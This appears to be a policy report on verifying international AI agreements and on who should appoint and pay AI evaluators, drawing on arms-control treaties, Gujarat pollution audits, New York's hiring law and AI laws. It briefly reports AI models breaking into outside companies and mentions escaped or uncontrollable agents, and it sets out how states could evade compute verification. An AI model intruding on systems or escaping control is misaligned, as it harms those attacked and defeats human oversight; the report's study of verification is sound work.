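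Coe and Vaynman support the argument with records of negotiations. After the First World War, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have kept track of this. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

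Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the programmes also ran his personal security, so inspecting it could have revealed how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war, but refusing inspection is weak evidence of guilt when an innocent state would also refuse.

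The documents show that officials weighed the trade-off, though it is harder to establish that the trade-off decided the outcome each time. Other historians of arms control give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents object mainly because neither state will accept inspections deep enough to reassure them.

Like a warship, a large data centre is big, expensive and slow to build. The computing its chips do is more like the output of an aircraft factory, because lawful and forbidden work can look the same from outside. Inspecting AI also carries a greater risk of theft than inspecting missiles did, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model, while a Soviet inspector couldn't take an American missile home.

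### How treaties limit what inspectors see

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. The United States then proposed giving inspectors access to only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the inspections would catch enough. The negotiations led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

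Other agreements have used similar compromises. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for managed access, which lets the host cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter. The host must then make a reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons. The first START treaty, between the United States and the Soviet Union, used counting rules that attributed an agreed number of warheads to each type of missile. An AI agreement could similarly treat every registered chip as running at full speed all year. Inspectors would not have to measure how much each chip was used, but the count would overstate the computing done by honest owners whose chips sat idle.

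Inspections under New START, a later treaty, show that inspectors may need to see very little. The team arrived at a missile base at short notice, and the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose with the warheads covered. The inspectors then counted the covered objects, which told them the number of warheads but not the design.

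The treaty set a yearly quota of inspections, and even a small quota can be enough to detect a violation large enough to matter. Suppose a state declares 400 missiles with one warhead each, and its rival may check ten missiles a year. If the state has secretly put two extra warheads on 40 of them, adding 80 in total, ten random checks have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year, and an 88% chance within two years. If only four missiles carry extra warheads, the chance in the first year falls to about 10%, but the eight added warheads would hardly change the balance of power.

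Counting covered objects does not prove that they are warheads, so researchers have designed information barriers, which are sealed instruments that measure an object's radiation, compare it with an agreed standard and display only pass or fail. It is difficult to build one that both sides trust, because the warhead's owner fears that it will leak the design and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to pass everything. Secure chips that test an AI model and release only a score raise the same two fears.

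### What an AI agreement would count

Most proposals for AI agreements would count chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that electricity has too many other uses to be a good guide, while algorithms and data take up little space and are easy to hide. They define large-scale AI work as work that needs thousands of advanced chips for several months.

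*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with locating the chips, then covers how to confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run and that a state's test results are genuine. Scher and Thiergart were both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on detecting unauthorised development and groups ten methods by how much access the suspected state has to give.

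Baker and colleagues want each state to declare its large data centres and what it used them for. Its rival would then need to verify four things:

1. The declared models and outputs came from the declared data and code.
2. They comply with the agreed rules, for example by passing a test for help with weapons.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The state has no undeclared data centres large enough to matter.

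A cheater would choose whichever violation inspectors were least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 30% of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a careful cheater would be about 30%. Better tests of declared models would not raise that chance.

For known data centres, inspectors could use compute accounting. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors confirm that lawful work used 20 million, the remaining 1.6 million are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But ten such sites would have 16 million unexplained chip-hours in total, so a state that could spread one run across several sites could carry out the forbidden run even though each site passed inspection.

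Random sampling would help inspectors find missing chips. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who chose 600 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing. They would need to see the chips before the state could return the missing ones, but would not need to know what any chip was computing. This is probably the best AI equivalent of counting covered warheads.

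*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is broader than the proposals that begin with chips. It analyses five families of possible agreements, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the project was based. The initiative says an ideal scheme would show that a state is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. A summary of the same name by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, notes that the analysis assumes difficult technical and political conditions, so its conclusions are more useful for adversaries such as the United States and China, which could not count on goodwill.

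### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle check all four points, so if one layer failed, the others could still check them.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | New technology needed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | Yes, and possibly new chips | A rival may control the design or manufacture |
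| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips | Yes; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Hard to build and secure |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs of work | Yes, including better ways to interpret the readings | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | No | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts from staff | No | People may lie convincingly |
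| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and hacking | No | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people need no new technology. They work best when many people would have to keep the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With only 20 people, it would be 18%. A state could also lower the odds of a report by watching its staff closely or choosing loyal people. And staff do not decide independently whether to report when they have all seen what happens to informers. Baker and colleagues suggest giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors and letting them see some of what their employer has declared. Staff reporting may become less reliable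 as AI takes over more of the work and developers need fewer people.

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart also argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. That is plausible for counting chips, which reveals little beyond a site's size and location. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Relying on access is much less plausible for establishing what the chips are computing, because inspectors would need to see code, data or weights, which raises the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

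The technical layers would take longer and could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. NVIDIA shipped roughly that many data-centre chips in 2023, so replacing today's much larger stock would probably cost more. Separate monitoring devices would avoid that expense, but precise monitoring might require one per chip, or millions in total. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. At a site with 100,000 chips, sensors with a 5% margin of error could miss the work of 5,000 chips, enough to count as large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition.

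One promising device is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. But they said the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. Baker and colleagues reported that by early 2025, little or no work was being done on most of the specific problems they listed. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on such devices, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for a broader range of hardware.

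These are expert judgements, not the results of trials. Baker and colleagues relied on published work and 18 interviews, and they released their report before peer review. They found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they thought of, but a state with a large intelligence service might well think of others. Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

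### Hidden sites, better software and old definitions

A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underground, under water or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that inspectors track the chips instead of searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and check on it until it was destroyed. People who worked on a hidden data centre could also reveal it, and a state that wanted one under water might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them.

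Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold, some of which may have been smuggled. It also fails if a state can make advanced chips in a secret factory. So an agreement would be easier to verify if states reached it soon, before many more untracked chips enter use.

Spreading a training run across many small sites is another way to hide it. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly internally but send only a little outside, which would be enough to answer users' questions but not to train a large model with other groups. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read any code. But they think inspectors might still have to monitor quite small data centres.

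Better software is harder to deal with. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and improved methods halve that number every year. After a little over four years, it would need fewer than 5,000, which is within the margin of error for the site in the earlier example. Faster chips would shorten the time further.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't prevent violations indefinitely. They want it to cover the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or expensive experiments with algorithms, but at a high cost. This approach is reasonable if defences can catch up, but it helps little if a danger has no good defence or if a few stolen copies of a model could do serious harm. Eight extra warheads add little to a force of hundreds,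 but an advanced model, once trained, may not need thousands of chips to be dangerous.

Definitions go out of date too. A treaty that limited the size of training runs would not cover gains from further training, or from using more computing power to answer each question. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover both. Baker and colleagues avoid defining "large-scale" by the performance of today's best chips, because consumer chips may eventually match it. They expect policymakers to revise the thresholds.

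Revising a treaty's technical definitions could be politically difficult, since any change would probably favour one side. The treaty could instead expire unless both states renewed the definitions every year or two. That would give each state regular chances to leave, but obsolete definitions might be worse, because both states could comply with the treaty while doing what it was meant to prevent.

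### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about inspecting each other. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

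The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for a US-China AI dialogue in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the two countries had established the dialogue, and he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. Bessent has also said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

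None of these topics requires either state to count the other's chips or check its training runs. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a way to report incidents, not comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

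Exchanging testing methods could make later verification easier, because two states can't verify that a model passed a test until they agree on the test. A channel for reporting AI incidents largely avoids the trade-off between transparency and security. If an AI agent attacks a country's hospital computers, that country can see the damage without inspecting anyone, although it may not know who sent the agent or whether the attack was an accident.

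Even this modest channel depends on domestic checks on AI companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Until companies have to report, either government might learn of an escaped agent only when the other complained.

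## Who should appoint and pay verifiers, and what does the law require?

Domestic checks on AI companies depend partly on who chooses and pays the verifiers. In many industries the company being audited does both, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where economists changed how factories' pollution auditors got their work and measured the effects.

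### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit an audit every year. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports the results to the state regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards that the system had on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row.

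But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Working with the regulator, the economists ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half of them to a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

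1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

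To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. This put all the pollutants on the same scale. They averaged the water results and the air results separately, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average. An auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low could therefore still score well, but auditors usually erred by reporting too little pollution.

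The researchers also had staff repeat readings at factories that had stayed in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but only 41% met it in the repeat readings. The auditors had placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. The auditors were apparently making up results that would pass without attracting attention.

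Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported 85% of readings as within the limits, but only 56% of the repeat readings were. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, about a third of their passes were false. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. On the same assumption, about 8% of passes in the new system were false.

The improvement doesn't seem to have come from better auditors choosing to work in the new system. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 in the second year, and the same firms reported higher pollution under the new rules.

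About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the new system than among those in the old one, and the dirtiest factories had improved most. Duflo and colleagues think the factories cut pollution because they expected the regulator to get more reliable reports. The factories had reason to worry, because the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment.

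The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them all together. Some weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonuses helped. The researchers argue that the parts reinforce one another. Without repeat readings, a factory could bribe a better-paid auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would attract business even with repeat readings. And a randomly assigned auditor would still have to skip work if the fee didn't cover a full audit.

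The new rules also did not get more factories to file reports. About 30% of factories under each system submitted no audit in a typical year, some because they said they were not eligible.

### New York's hiring law

New York City has had a similar but much larger problem with missing audits. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

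The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For example, if it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a lower ratio and keep using the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

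Nobody can tell from this how many of the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and outsiders can't see how it makes hiring decisions. An employer with no published audit might also not use such software, or might have kept its audit private.

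Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had reason not to publish them, because doing so could lead to a discrimination case that cost far more than the maximum fine. *Null Compliance* puts that fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

The audits that did take place may not have been very deep either. Most employers that use such software rent it from a vendor, and neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or to the system behind the scores.

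Enforcement depended on complaints, but job seekers seldom know enough about an employer's software to complain. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible for the law.

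The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

If all 17 were real violations and the department had fined the one company it caught the maximum for a full year, the expected fine for each violator would have been about $32,000. A company that published nothing would have faced an even lower risk of a fine, since reviewers had no document to examine. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and asking for demonstrations of their software.

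Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems when they write rules for AI developers. A company's annual revenue is much easier to check than the weight its managers give to a score, so a revenue threshold leaves less room for interpretation. A single public register of audits would show which companies had not filed one. But someone also has to read the audits carefully. In New York, more than two years passed before another official body established that the city had not been doing this.

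### Evaluators that refuse payment, and one that accepts it

AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which removes the most obvious reason to please them, but it still needs them to grant it access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reports that companies gave METR non-public access and free computing for its early pilots, and that METR wanted formal commitments on access but did not yet have any.

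An unpaid evaluator may also have to let the company comment on its work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR received no payment for its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the public summary. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement, so readers can at least take it into account.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that some critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Social ties are common in such a small field, and refusing payment does not remove them. A second evaluator with a different background could help by checking METR's conclusions.

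Anthropic also pays Accenture, which will evaluate Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and try to provoke them into misbehaving. Accenture will do this through its AI business, Faculty, under an arrangement announced on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because of the work's "importance and urgency", but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

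Accenture also has a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture*, 2025). Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so if its evaluators reported a serious flaw in Claude, Accenture could lose sales.

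Accounting firms have faced the same conflict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them.

There is no evidence that Accenture has softened any finding about Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. A reputation for rigour could help it win that work if developers want a report the public will believe. But Gujarat's auditors also had many potential clients, who rewarded leniency.

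On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators, at a minimum, to meet three conditions:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- No payment or other reward depends on what the evaluator finds.

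Accenture appears to fail the second condition because of its joint business group with Anthropic. METR meets the second and third under its own funding policy, although it accepts free use of the companies' models.

These conditions would not fully solve the problem in Gujarat, because they don't specify who chooses the evaluator. An auditor could be independently owned, do no other business with a factory and charge a fixed fee, yet still lose the factory's business after an honest report. The letter presents the conditions as a minimum, and a rule on who appoints the evaluator would be a useful addition.

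### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025 they estimated this at about $10 million to $50 million, based on annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society groups. It would decide which evaluators were qualified and move them to a different company after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated against them would face sanctions.

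The money should not be hard to find. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, at least four times the largest contribution in the proposal. Persuading a company to give up control over who spends it is probably harder. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, provide the first funding. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company that disliked the fund's evaluators could stop paying or refuse to admit them. Evaluators might then try to please the fund's largest contributors instead of a single client. A legal duty to contribute and to admit whoever the fund chose would largely prevent this.

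Rotating auditors is unlikely to be enough by itself. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could work for one factory, but a lenient auditor could move to another factory that also wanted leniency.

Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations than for pollution audits because far fewer evaluators are qualified. At least 34 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment, while only a handful of organisations can assess frontier AI models in depth. Some of these would also have conflicts of interest involving a particular developer. But even a random choice among three or four evaluators would stop a developer from picking the most sympathetic one. Developers could object to an evaluator because of security concerns or a conflict of interest, as long as a neutral body ruled on the objection.

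Repeat checks would also work for some AI evaluations. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests and compare the scores, which should add no more than about a fifth to the cost of testing. The fund could then pay accurate evaluators a bonus, which would not break the open letter's rule on payment as long as it depended on agreement with the second team and not on whether the findings pleased the developer.

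A second team can't check a judgement such as "the risk is low" the way it can check a measurable result, because there is no agreed test for it. Paying evaluators a bonus when the second team agrees with them could do harm, since they might avoid unusual conclusions that they expect it to reject. It would be safer to pay accuracy bonuses only for measurable results and to publish any disagreements about judgements.

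### Evaluators backed by the government

A fund can choose an evaluator, but it can't force a company to give that evaluator access. In September 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the US government should use its influence to get independent evaluators into AI companies. The evaluators would investigate incidents and stay inside the companies permanently, reading internal messages and logs, talking to executives and reporting concerns directly to officials.

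Leicht gives several reasons for using independent organisations instead of government inspectors. The government lacks the necessary experts, and its departments are competing for control of AI policy, so expertise built up in one department could go to waste if another took charge. Evaluators already know how the companies work, and safety staff might be less open with officials. He also thinks having officials work inside private companies every day would be too intrusive.

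He accepts that evaluators who get on well with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them, but he thinks the danger is greater while companies can decide whether to admit evaluators. A company can't send away an evaluator with government backing, so the evaluator is freer to criticise it. The Gujarat results support this, since auditors reported more honestly when factories could not replace them.

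Leicht would prefer a law, but he doubts Congress will pass one in time. As a first step, he wants the White House simply to tell companies what it expects. He thinks they would comply because OpenAI and Anthropic won't want to endanger their plans to sell shares by suing the government, and Meta and xAI won't want to damage their relations with it. Later, the government could sign formal agreements with evaluators, or an industry body could set standards for evaluators.

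This could happen quickly, but it would make evaluators dependent on the administration instead of the companies. A president could order a thorough investigation of one company and leave a political ally alone. Officials could also ignore a report they didn't like, since Leicht would give evaluators little authority beyond what the government asked them to do. He admits that the arrangement is objectionable and would replace one concentration of power with another. A law could reduce these risks by setting out when an investigation must take place and requiring the evaluator to publish at least a summary.

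Leicht also warns against relying on a single organisation. He thinks METR is closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo some way behind. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has similarly said that a handful of organisations should not control oversight, according to The Straits Times.

### Laws and voluntary commitments

Governments have begun to set rules for frontier developers and the people who check them. Only some of these rules require an outside check.

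| Instrument | What it requires, and of whom | Timing and penalty | What it gives outside verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage serious risks; those that sign the Code must get independent assessments in certain situations | In force; signing the Code is voluntary, but breaking the Act can lead to fines | Independent assessments in those situations |
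| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | In force; civil penalties | Public documents to check, but no right to enter a company |
| California SB 813 | Sets up a state framework for independent verification organisations | Signed in September 2026 | Official standards for verifiers |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors | Signed in September 2026 | A public list of auditors; being on it does not open a company's files |
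| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | From January 2027; civil penalties | Public documents to check, but no right to enter a company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits | From January 2028 | A required outside audit |
| White House Accord | Asks companies that signed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | Signed in September 2026; voluntary, with no legal penalty | Whatever access each company agrees to |
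| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Would license organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks acceptably low | Introduced in July 2026; not law | Assessment by licensed outsiders, if it passes |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the developers they cover to publish their safety frameworks, so verifiers can compare a developer's public conduct with its promises. Neither law lets verifiers inside a company, and confirming what managers did in private would still take access to internal records.

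Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit. The audit's depth will depend on what the auditor can demand to see. Developers will commission the audits themselves, as factories in Gujarat did. The state could make the audits more reliable by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of the work.

The Illinois requirement also starts late, in January 2028. If capability doubles every four months, models will by then be more than eight times as capable as they were at the end of 2026. Until then, the deepest outside checks in the United States will probably continue to depend on contracts like METR's with Anthropic.

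The White House Accord does little to change this. It is one page long, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNBC. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", which suggests he won't press them to do more.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported California's two new laws on verifiers. OpenAI formally endorsed them the day the governor signed them, but said it would prefer the federal government to require technical assessments. Companies may want one national standard rather than many state ones, and they may also expect little difficulty complying with rules they helped to shape. CNBC reports that Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar systems of independent verification organisations.

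The FRONTIER Act would create such a system nationally. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) begin their argument for the bill with the July attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's later disclosure that its models had broken into three outside companies. The public learned about these incidents largely because the companies chose to reveal them. Freedman and Hadfield want licensed experts to judge whether companies' precautions are good enough. They also expect the bill to create a market for verification and give insurers evidence they could use to price catastrophe risk.

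Freedman has an interest in the bill because his nonprofit, Fathom, promoted the idea of independent verification organisations and helped draft the text. He told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers might depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Verifiers would risk losing their licences, but so did Gujarat's auditors, who still filed false reports. If the bill lets developers choose among licensed verifiers, the most lenient may get the most business. The government would need to assign verifiers or regularly repeat part of their work, and then act on the findings.

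The bill has sponsors from both parties, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, and OpenAI has supported its provision on verification organisations. But in September Leicht thought Congress might not have time to pass it, given the summer recess, the November elections and the start of a new Congress that he expected to be divided. He suggested sharpening parts of it and attaching them to another bill more likely to pass.

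## Have advisory and ethics boards changed company decisions?

A company can set up an advisory board to get outside scrutiny without waiting for a law or letting anyone test its models, and it is free to ignore the board's recommendations. DeepMind Health and OpenAI both took advice from such boards on how to carry out their plans, but the evidence that the boards changed the plans themselves is much weaker.

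### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would consider some of the hardest questions arising under the AI Principles, the company's 2018 ethical charter. He gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples.

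Google chose the eight members. They included a privacy researcher, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state, the president of the Heritage Foundation think tank and the head of a start-up that worked on energy and defence. They would meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Walker didn't say which internal documents the members could see or whether they could publish their own conclusions.

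Within a week, one member had declined the invitation and Google staff had petitioned against another, according to Time. On 4 April, Google ended the council, saying it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

This is weak evidence about whether Google would have followed the council's advice, because the council had no time to give any. The staff who protested had no formal power over the decision either, but they probably influenced Google more than the council did. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) had described the council as a way for Google to handle moral problems without scandals or employee protests. A board can hardly serve that purpose if the company's employees object to its members.

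### The reviewers at DeepMind Health

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up a health unit and announced a panel of independent reviewers in February 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, a mobile app that alerted doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggested a kidney injury. Streams did not yet use AI, but it used the records of patients in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and many people were wary of giving those to a Google-owned company.

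DeepMind picked the reviewers but gave them unusual freedom. They could investigate whatever they liked, signed no non-disclosure agreements and hired their own experts at DeepMind's expense. DeepMind required only an annual report from them. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example.

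DeepMind kept some control over the panel. Its head of applied AI had the final say on new reviewers, and the panel later agreed to give the company five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* reports that Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, generally approved of the panel's findings but thought the panel needed a data protection specialist.

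The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) published its first report in July 2017. A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) checked what DeepMind had done about it:

| What the panel raised in 2017 | What it found in June 2018 |
|---|---|
| DeepMind did too little to involve the public | A group of more than 50 patients and carers was advising DeepMind, but there was no cohesive plan for following up its priorities |
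| DeepMind should publish future contracts with public bodies | DeepMind had put its agreements with two more hospital trusts on its website |
| Streams had minor security weaknesses | DeepMind had fixed some and planned to fix others; the panel saw no need for another audit that year |
| Staff might start to ignore alerts if they got too many | DeepMind was looking at ways to match alerts to each person's role |
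| DeepMind explained its links with Google poorly | There was still "a very notable gap" |

This is a better record than most advisory boards leave, because it sets out the advice and the response side by side and includes a failure. But it doesn't show that the panel caused all the improvements. The day before the first report came out, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind patients' details to test Streams. DeepMind admitted it had paid too little attention to patients and the public, and after the ruling it might well have started a patient group without the panel's advice. DeepMind and the trust had also corrected a fault in their data-sharing agreement before the panel published its criticism of it.

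The security fixes are better evidence of the panel's influence. The panel commissioned the review that found the weaknesses, while the press and the regulator were mainly concerned with whether the hospital should have shared the data at all. The weaknesses were minor, but DeepMind might not have found them as soon without the panel.

### Advice about Google's control

In its second report, the panel examined how DeepMind Health would make money and how far it could resist its owner. DeepMind had made promises that went beyond what the law required, and the panel asked whether it would keep them under a new chief executive or if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told it not to.

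DeepMind promised on its website, for example, that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". Yet a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud storage. The panel thought the storage was secure and saw no plan to use patients' data for advertising. It still wanted DeepMind to explain the promise in plain language, because some people might think DeepMind was already breaking it.

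The panel recommended that DeepMind disclose its business model, specify what data it could ever transfer to the rest of Alphabet, and look for ways to make its voluntary promises last. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, Dominic King (2018) wrote that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. He pointed out that contracts gave hospitals full control of their data, but proposed nothing to prevent Alphabet from overriding the voluntary promises.

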